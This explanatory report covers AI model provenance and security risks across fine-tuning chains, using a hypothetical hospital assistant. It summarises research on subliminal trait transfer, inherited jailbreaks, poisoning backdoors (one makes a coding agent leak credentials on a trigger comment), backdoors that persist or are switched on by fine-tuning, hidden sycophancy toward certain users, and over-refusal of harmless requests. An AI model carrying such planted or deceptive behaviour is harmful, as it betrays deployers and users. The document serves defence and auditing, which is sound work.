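A deployer who learns of an undeclared teacher can't always judge its influence by reading the data it generated. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (LoRA is a common kind of adapter), Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loved a certain animal. The teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and used 10,000 of the rest to train an adapter on a fresh copy of the same model, the student, which never saw the instruction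 about the animal. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about animal preferences. Among the students trained on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, the most affected mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this when teacher and student share a base. A simplified version for squared error takes a few lines. Let both models start from weights θ0. The teacher takes a small training step on some loss L, for instance one that falls as it mentions wolves more often, so its weights change by d = −ε∇L(θ0), with ε small and positive. Now take any prompt x, such as a list of numbers. The teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by approximately J(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small training step that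 reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

s = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where η is the step size. It follows that

d · s = η‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's. To first order, it lowers L or leaves it unchanged, whatever the prompt was about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and d · s can be negative. The argument covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, but the students in the wolf experiment saw only sampled numbers.

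A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent concepts differently internally, so the same numbers won't necessarily push another model towards the same animal.

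Researchers still dispute how much the shared base matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They found some transfer in every condition, though with number sequences it was usually far weaker. Among the small Pythia models, 97 per cent of students that shared the teacher's base showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

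The advantage of a shared base was less clear when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its sampled text. There, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models, so effects of this size may not carry over to commercial models or more serious traits.

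A model can also transfer traits without generating text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a model with a given preference only scores and selects existing data. Tang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that transfer can occur between model families through ordinary language. Transfer through selection makes it more important to record filters such as the one behind FineMath, though nobody has shown that FineMath passed on any hidden trait.

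Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model. Tests can also miss the effect. When Nief and colleagues asked their most affected student the same questions without the default system prompt, its wolf rate fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

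In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait survives several rounds of training one model on another's output. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences it generated. They used that copy's numbers to train another copy, and continued for ten generations. The owl-trained teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

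Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation model did not mention owls, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting teachers because a large share of those teachers' output passed the number filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical. Each generation also started from the same base model, the condition that most favours transfer.

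### CTGT's test of DeepSeek's censorship

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models, reported that a student model had not picked up a trait of its teacher. According to Semafor, the company trained the student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and AI models from four American laboratories judged the answers. For example, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student described evidence of "internment-type facilities".

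*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes using DeepSeek as a teacher for finance tasks, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the student. The post reports that the distilled model behaved like its American base on political questions. This fits the research on subliminal learning, which would predict little transfer through unrelated text because the teacher and student did not share a base. The result does not show what would happen if someone fine-tuned DeepSeek's own weights or trained a student on DeepSeek's answers about Chinese politics.

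CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and Gorlla told Semafor that firms in regulated industries hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases partly because they fear inherited censorship. Semafor reports that CTGT does not use Chinese models in the products it sells, but the company still benefits if customers worry less about distillation. The study covered one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not pass on. Semafor's suggestion that Chinese models therefore pose less of a security risk goes beyond what CTGT tested.

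Students can also change in ways that are hard to predict from the teacher's behaviour. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that, after training on a teacher's safe refusals of harmful requests, several student models became easier to jailbreak, with success rates rising by up to 16.6 percentage points. Deployers therefore still have to test the student, even if they know that the teacher was safe or censored.

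### A record that includes data generators

For each fine-tuning stage, a useful record would name every model that generated, rewrote, filtered or labelled the data, and every reward model or judge. It would identify the exact checkpoint, or the version and dates of use for a hosted model, because a name like "Qwen3" covers many different models. It would also state whether the student learned from the teacher's text or its probabilities, and which base model each started from, since these affect how easily a trait might pass from teacher to student.

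The record should also include the instructions given to each model. The teacher in the wolf experiment was an ordinary copy of Qwen, so a fingerprint of its weights would have matched the official release. Its preference for wolves came entirely from the system prompt.

In the hospital's case, firm 3's entry for D3 might list 10,000 discharge letters, the version of the commercial model that wrote them, the prompts it received and the date. If firm 3 had used a classifier to remove poor letters, the entry would name the classifier and link to a description of its training data. Firm 3 would not have to investigate the commercial model's history. If every developer recorded the models it used directly and linked to those models' records, anyone could follow the chain upstream without guessing which model a name refers to.

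The chain would still end at the first supplier that publishes nothing, and it would probably end at a closed commercial model. But firm 3 can easily record its own step, because the script that calls the generating model already contains the model's name. Anyone reconstructing that step years later may have to infer which model was used from a default setting, as Adhikesaven and colleagues had to do for DR Tulu.

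## Weaknesses and planted behaviour inherited from earlier models

Even if every firm in the hospital's chain recorded its own step, the assistant would still run on weights that other people trained first. Those weights can contain unintended flaws, such as a vulnerability to certain wordings that bypass the model's refusals. They can also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted to appear only when a particular trigger is present. The hospital would want to know whether later training removed either problem.

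### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how often jailbreaks developed with a public base model also work on private models fine-tuned from it. They took eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and fine-tuned each on five public datasets of general instructions, code or maths. They then developed prompts for 100 harmful requests without sending anything to the fine-tuned model under attack. They counted a prompt as transferring only if it worked on both the base and the fine-tuned model.

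Their strongest method transferred in 62.6 to 89.0 per cent of cases, depending on the base, when averaged over the five fine-tunes. Four methods that took no account of the target's base did much worse, and three of them never exceeded 25.4 per cent. The fourth reached 40.2 per cent on fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, but its prompts came from that model and a close relative. On fine-tunes of the other seven bases, it reached at most 21.8 per cent.

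Knowing the base did not guarantee success. A well-known older method, applied to the base alone, transferred in only 9.4 to 39.6 per cent of cases. The strongest method also used the four other fine-tunes of the same base, so its results do not apply to an attacker who has only the base. Anyone can make such fine-tunes from a public model, but here the same team made all five with similar public data. The other four therefore probably resembled the target more closely than an attacker's own fine-tunes would resemble a company's private model.

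Other changes to the fine-tuned models had little effect on the transfer rate. Adding preference training lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points, and 4-bit quantisation by at most 5. The hospital therefore could not expect its host's quantisation to remove an inherited jailbreak.

All eight models are small, and the newest dates from 2024. The attacker also knew the base model's name. Current commercial models are much larger, and many run behind separate filters, so the percentages do not predict results for them. The experiment does show that fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a base model's weaknesses largely in place.

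### Why a shared base would carry a weakness along

A model converts each prompt into activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on to one another, and fine-tuning usually changes these only moderately. In a much simplified picture, let h(x) be the activations that the base computes for prompt x, and suppose that it refuses whenever the score w·h(x) is above a threshold c. A jailbreak rewords the request so that the score falls below c by some margin,

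m = c − w·h(x) > 0.

If fine-tuning raises the score for this prompt by Δ, the jailbreak still works as long as Δ is smaller than m. The jailbreak is therefore likely to transfer when it works on the base model by a wide margin and fine-tuning has not changed the activations much.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that the same two factors matter in practice, although real refusals do not depend on a single threshold. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with ten answers per prompt. To measure similarity, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's neighbours in each model, meaning the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs in both models' lists divided by the number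 in at least one.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, so it may not be limited to small models.

Such a correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity deliberately. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, using three pairs from different families. The models' activations became more alike and jailbreaks transferred better, although the imitating model had never seen the other's answers to harmful requests. Tan and colleagues found a further sign that the weakness is already present in the base model. A simple linear classifier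 could predict which jailbreaks would carry over to the base's fine-tunes using only the base's activations.

### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

The hospital can test its assistant against a list of known jailbreaks, but it has no such list for a backdoor because only the person who planted it knows the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned documents, which pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, to the training data.

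Earlier studies generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

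The backdoor in these experiments made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure during pre-training. A more complex behaviour might need more poisoned documents, but they found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

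If this holds for larger models, a model card that lists datasets by name and size cannot rule out poisoning. Even a full copy of the corpus might not help until someone knew what to search for. An investigator who had discovered a trigger could then search the corpus for documents that contained it and find out which other models had been trained on them.

### Backdoors through later rounds of training

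Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data.

A short calculation shows why later training may leave a backdoor alone. Let Lb be the loss on the planted behaviour, which is low when the model reliably performs it in response to the trigger, and let Lc be the loss on the clean training data. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −η∇Lc. To first order, the loss on the planted behaviour after the step is

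Lb(θ − η∇Lc) ≈ Lb(θ) − η ∇Lb · ∇Lc.

If the clean data never contains the trigger, nothing in Lc directly penalises the planted behaviour. The product of the two gradients may then be close to zero, leaving the backdoor largely unchanged. Because both behaviours depend on the same weights, clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. A developer who knew the trigger could train the model on triggered prompts with correct answers, but an unsuspecting developer has no reason to do this.

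*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through two further stages of training. The models are agents that fix software bugs, and the backdoor makes an agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when it reads a particular comment in some code. In the experiment, a developer who doesn't suspect the backdoor fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean examples of successful work, then applies reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks.

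Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts that contained the trigger. Zhan and colleagues also tested a version they had strengthened before handing the model over. The table gives the success rates after each of the developer's stages.

| Model | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
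| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each test used 100 prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning shown in the table amount to one or two cases each. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the ordinary backdoor's rate in the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know why, or whether the rise would recur.

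A rate of 7 per cent can still be dangerous, since the credentials only have to leak once. If the backdoor leaked them with independent probability p each time the model encountered the trigger, the chance of at least one leak in k encounters would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten encounters, this is about 52 per cent when p = 0.07 and 89 per cent when p = 0.2. The true figures may be lower if the backdoor works only in certain contexts.

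The backdoored 30B model would also have been easy to detect from its benchmark score for anyone who knew which model it was meant to be. The clean version solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 per cent when the developer received it. The same comparison would not have exposed the 7B models, because the clean original solved none of the tasks and both backdoored versions solved 9 per cent by the end of the developer's training.

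Zhan and colleagues mention Cursor's Composer 2 as a commercial example of this approach, but do not present it as compromised. Cursor put Kimi K2.5 through continued pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then extensive reinforcement learning. The experiment did not include continued pre-training, so its results may not apply directly to Composer 2.

A backdoor can also survive training on a different task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a model that leaked its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, it still leaked them about 40 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at classifying news was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) examines a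 longer sequence of fine-tuning, in which users train first on clean examples of the poisoned task and then on code or maths.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that some backdoors survive safety training. The newer work adds training stages that resemble commercial practice and shows that attackers can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent. It also confirms that clean training often weakens backdoors considerably. Zhan and colleagues lowered the backdoor's success rate further in the 7B model by continuing the supervised fine-tuning, but did not remove the backdoor entirely.

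### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

Even thorough testing of a base model may not show whether it will be safe after fine-tuning. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared small models that behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. Fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so the attacker needed neither a special prompt nor advance knowledge of the victim's data.

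One of these models, a version of Microsoft's Phi-2, was meant to insert an advertising phrase into its answers. It did so in 0.3 per cent of answers before fine-tuning, and in between 43.8 and 65.3 per cent after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on code, maths or medical questions. After the same number of steps on a set of general instructions, the rate was only 0.6 per cent. The attack therefore depended heavily on the victim's choice of data, but the medical questions, which were the closest match to firm 3's work, did activate it.

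Another version of the attack removed a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks worked on the prepared Llama 3.2 3B in 3.1 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and in 55.5 to 94.7 per cent afterwards. Part of this rise came from ordinary fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even without an attack. Jailbreaks worked on the official version of the same model in 11.0 to 42.7 per cent of cases after fine-tuning. The prepared model was also worse at some tasks before fine-tuning, scoring 56.4 per cent on a maths benchmark against 68.5 per cent for the official version. This gap is a useful warning sign, but only for someone who has the official version to compare.

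*Dormant Backdoor* describes another attack that fine-tuning activates and that requires no knowledge of the victim's task. Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour that was not designed to respond to it. *All-in-One* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning an attacked Llama 3.1 8B model on two datasets. Training on WikiText, a set of encyclopaedia articles, activated the planted behaviour within 100 steps, with success rates of 71 per cent for inserted content and 93 per cent for a backdoor. Both rates were still high after 1,500 steps. When the model was trained on programming tasks, the backdoor's success rate was 14 per cent at step 200 and fell to zero by step 400, while the inserted content did not appear at any step measured up to then. Nobody has yet established which kinds of data activate the behaviour and which erase it.

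Egashira and colleagues showed that quantisation can act as a trigger in the same way, and Gloaguen and colleagues build on that work. The hospital's host quantised the model as the final step, so if firm 3 tested the model before handing it over, it tested different weights from those now used to draft discharge letters. Tests of the final file are more informative, though they would still miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

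### Code shipped with the model

Some model repositories contain program code as well as weights. A new architecture may need code that the standard libraries lack, so the developer supplies it and the user's computer runs it when loading the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require such code. It also cites a study of five platforms by Siddiq and colleagues, which found more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's system.

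Li and colleagues showed that malicious model code can steal secrets from a firm's fine-tuning data, even if the training computer is offline. The code makes the model memorise items such as passwords for online services, and the attacker later retrieves them by querying the finished model. In the standard set-up, which trained an adapter on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack recovered more than 98 per cent of the targeted secrets character for character. The researchers had planted test secrets in the data, so this figure does not measure how many real secrets a typical dataset contains. But if firm 3 had fine-tuned on records with patients' names and numbers, keeping its computers offline would not have been enough to protect those records.

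Weights do nothing until a program loads them, and a backdoor in them acts through the model's answers or through an agent that follows those answers. Loading the weights with a different program does not remove the backdoor. Malicious code can interfere directly with the computer or the training process, but a user can read it, run it in isolation or replace it with a trusted implementation of the same architecture. Reading it may not be enough, since Li and colleagues report that their attack got past code audits and detectors that look for backdoors in trained models. Replacing the code after fine-tuning would be too late, because the secrets would already be in the weights.

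A fingerprint of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the accompanying code, so a complete provenance record needs fingerprints of both, and of several other components. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists adapters, tokenisers and the software libraries a model depends on as possible points of attack.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

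Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger by chance. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. Searching prompts for strange words would not have exposed the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor*, because its trigger was the length of the input.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a method that does not require guessing the trigger or the behaviour. The tester fine-tunes a known benign model to match the suspect model's activations, then runs both models on many prompts and measures the remaining difference between their activations. The difference should be small on most prompts, but it tends to be larger on prompts related to the trigger because the benign model has not learned the hidden behaviour. The tester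 can then examine those prompts more closely.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests its detector on models from several families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek, with hidden behaviour that came from supervised fine-tuning, poisoned preference data, reinforcement learning or adapters. This variety makes it less likely that the detector responds only to a side effect of one training method. One model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but was not supposed to react to an ordinary mention of the books. The paper also considers an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the model to evade it.

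The method still assumes the tester has a benign model for comparison, and the clean base model is the obvious choice. If the hospital knew its assistant descended from θ0, it could compare the two and look for behaviour that one of the later firms had added. But if the developer of θ0 had planted the backdoor, both models would contain it and the comparison might show nothing. The tester also needs prompts close enough to the trigger to produce a visible difference.

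Comparative tests give little reason to rely on a single defence. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of published attacks and defences under common conditions. Defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training. Many attacks were just as unreliable. Some that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on newer models than on earlier ones, and a backdoor reported to carry over between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A published success rate is therefore a poor guide to how an attack or a detector will perform on another model. If a detector finds nothing in the hospital's assistant, that is at best weak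 evidence that the assistant has no planted behaviour.

### Whether naming the base helps attackers

Suppliers could argue that naming a base model tells attackers which model to practise on. Tan and colleagues' results lend this some support. Their prompts usually transferred best to fine-tunes of the model they were developed on, so the name of the base is valuable to an attacker who, as in their study, cannot query the target at all.

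Knowing the right base was not essential, though. Prompts developed on the wrong base often still worked more than 60 per cent of the time, and those from one Qwen model transferred better to a fine-tune of DeepSeek than to a fine-tune of that Qwen model. An attacker who can query the target can try prompts from several likely bases, or train a stand-in on the target's harmless answers, as Angell and colleagues did. People can often infer the base from a model's answers or from leftover clues, and users identified the bases of Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 without the suppliers' help.

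Concealing the base model protects even less against backdoors, because whoever planted one already knows the trigger. In the scenario Zhan and colleagues studied, the attacker can place the trigger in a public code repository and wait for any affected agent to read it. The attacker does not need to know which companies used the compromised base, though knowing might help in choosing a target.

Not knowing the base model hurts defenders more than attackers. If researchers published a new jailbreak for the base, the hospital would not know to retest its assistant. It also could not compare its model's benchmark scores with those of the official version, and it would have no obvious reference model for a detector that needs one. Guessing the base is less useful to the hospital than to an attacker, who can try again after a few wasted prompts. If the hospital guesses wrong, it may check its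 assistant against an unrelated model and be falsely reassured by the result.

A supplier may be able to name its base and still make inherited jailbreaks less effective. Tan and colleagues propose that fine-tuners secretly rearrange and rescale the base's weights before training, without changing its answers. On the four bases they tested, this lowered the transfer rate from 67.2–89.0 per cent to 18.2–31.2 per cent. None of the six existing defences they tried brought it below 47.4 per cent.

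Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model no longer shares the public model's internal representations. This is only partly convincing, because rearranging the units inside a layer should not by itself change what the model learns from ordinary gradient training. The rescaling may be responsible instead, since it changes how much each training step affects different weights. The defence therefore needs independent tests, preferably on larger models, before suppliers rely on it.

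A supplier that still worried about attackers could name the base model to its customers in confidence. The hospital could then run its own checks, but an outside researcher who found a backdoor in that model would not know to warn the hospital.

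## What an undisclosed fine-tuning stage changes and what traces it leaves

Firm 2, whose training stage nobody recorded, may not have meant any harm. Suppose it trained firm 1's model on Dutch questions with helpful answers and shared the result without writing a new model card. That stage could still have weakened the refusals firm 1 had trained into the model, and the hospital would have had no reason to check.

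### Safety loss from harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model that refuses harmful requests can make it comply with more of them, even when the training data is benign. Li and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning security, call this change safety alignment drift. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. Their definition also covers models that start to refuse harmless requests.

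The gradient calculation for backdoors also applies to refusals. If the gradient of the loss on refusing harmful requests has a negative dot product with the gradient of the loss on firm 2's data, training on that data makes the model worse at refusing them. Firm 2's data contains no harmful requests, so nothing in it corrects the change. A negative dot product is plausible because training on helpful answers teaches a model to start answering at once. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research in which the gradients for safety and usefulness conflicted.

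The loss of safety tends to grow with the length of training. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), attacks on Llama 3.1 8B went from almost never working to nearly always working within 20 passes through a harmful dataset. The trend was milder on maths and code, and none of the defences tested stopped it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reduced safety as the normal result of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on benign datasets, including PubMedQA, a set of medical questions close to firm 3's work. Screening the data does not reliably prevent this either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss benign ones that weaken safety.

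### Safety scores of public fine-tunes

Most of this research uses models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, but Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword search of the model cards, then used a language model to classify what each card documented. By this classification, 1,067 cards documented a training task, 362 documented a dataset and 147 documented any safety-related intent or measures.

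They picked a varied set by hand, not at random, from the better-documented cards, and kept two of the four families for testing. The final comparison covers eight Llama models and four Qwen models, each measured against the official instruction-tuned model of its family. It includes models that someone had deliberately made unsafe, and one of the eight Llama "fine-tunes" is Meta's own base model from before instruction tuning.

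The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and averages results on five sets of harmful requests. It fell by 4.9 points on average in the Llama group and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen group, but the change varied widely between models.

| Family | What the fine-tune was for | Change in safety score | Change in weights at one middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Conversation, with a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | 18.3% |
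| Llama | Calling software tools | −5.7 | 1.3% |
| Llama | Writing code | −3.1 | 18.3% |
| Llama | Removing refusals | −1.9 | 3.4% |
| Llama | Step-by-step instruction following | +6.2 | 2.4% |
| Qwen | Competitive programming | −13.5 | 1.9% |
| Qwen | Following harmful instructions | −2.7 | 0.2% |
| Qwen | Calling software tools | +18.5 | 0.1% |

Both the stated purpose and the size of the weight change were poor guides to the result. The model trained on safety data lost far more than the one built to stop refusing, and a programming model lost more than one trained on harmful instructions. The model with the smallest weight change in the table had the largest change in behaviour.

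Two of the Llama rows may not show a loss from fine-tuning. The safety-data model and the code model both differ from the official instruction-tuned model by 18.3 per cent, exactly as much as Meta's earlier base model does. Their makers may well have started from that base, which never had the instruction-tuned model's safety training and scored 17.5 points below it. Without these two models and the base itself, the average loss in the Llama group is only 0.9 points. If the two models did come from the base, the study measured their safety loss against the wrong parent.

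The scores are also rough. Three language models judged the answers, and in one large set they agreed unanimously on only about 22 per cent. Every model ran with the same system prompt, which included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and may have hidden some of the loss of safety. Refusing harmless requests is also a failure, as when a hospital assistant will not tell a nurse the toxic dose of paracetamol. All four Qwen fine-tunes refused harmless requests more often than the official model. The Qwen tool-calling model became safer partly by refusing more requests of every kind, and its score for accepting harmless ones fell by 29.7 points.

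Han and Takahashi propose repairing the loss with an adapter, computed from the official model's activations, that can be added to any fine-tune of the same base. On average it raised the Llama group's safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. But the deployer has to know which base family the model belongs to. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing the same kind of loss, is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning, who is considered best placed to make the repair. For firm 2's stage, nobody knows who that developer is. *SafeTune* also leaves open whether a repair survives further rounds of fine-tuning, so firm 3's stage could have undone any earlier repair.

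### Narrow training data with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave in areas the examples did not cover. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with three other kinds of data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied six of those models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They describe the models trained on risky financial advice as misaligned in general, not only about money.

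A model can learn to give bad medical advice by picking up many separate wrong facts, or by becoming more like the sort of character who gives bad advice. The second change would affect its answers on every subject. Wang and colleagues found evidence for it in internal persona features that control the misalignment.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If firm 2 had scraped a health forum full of dangerous home remedies, or generated its medical answers with an error-prone model, its data could have resembled Turner's. The risk is hard to quantify. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a typical evaluation, by Minegishi and colleagues, which used eight diagnostic prompts. A language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was coherent enough to judge. A rate from eight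 prompts shows that the behaviour exists, but is a poor guide to how often hospital staff would encounter it.

### Why tests of the finished model can miss the change

The hospital could test its assistant without knowing anything about firm 2. If it asked 300 questions drawn at random from normal use and found no bad answers, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. At 10,000 questions a month, that still allows up to 100 bad answers a month. The estimate also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If firm 2 had changed the answers on one subject out of 500 and the hospital had time to test 50 subjects, it would have a one in ten chance of even testing the changed subject.

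Some changes appear only with certain users. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. A language model acting as investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with them. It did much better with a tool that made the fine-tuned model write the user's side of a conversation. The fine-tuned model then produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts for one version and 14 of 16 for another.

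A test also needs a baseline. If a jailbreak works on the assistant 30 per cent of the time, the hospital cannot tell whether the base model was already that vulnerable or a later training stage made it so, unless it has results from the base model to compare.

### Comparing a model with its parent

Model diffing compares a model with the one it was trained from by running both on the same text and looking at where their internal activations or predictions differ. Training often causes differences even on unrelated text, so the tester does not have to guess which subject to ask about. But the method requires access to the earlier model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses model diffing to look for backdoors, uses the base model in every method it compares.

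Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 pieces of web text to a fine-tuned model and its parent. At each of the first five token positions they took the activations h from the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ = average of (h of the fine-tuned model − h of the parent).

The researchers then interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that made the model output the words closest to it. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated the changes from training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words including "stocks", "options" and "investments". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with a pitch for high-growth shares.

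To test how useful the activation differences were, the researchers gave them to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it what each fine-tuned model had been trained for. The agent saw none of the training data. With the activation differences and five prompts each to the original and fine-tuned models, it got the broad aim right for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the two models got it right for 39 per cent, using 50 prompts. The first agent gave a largely complete description of the training for 30 per cent of the models, and the second for 1 per cent.

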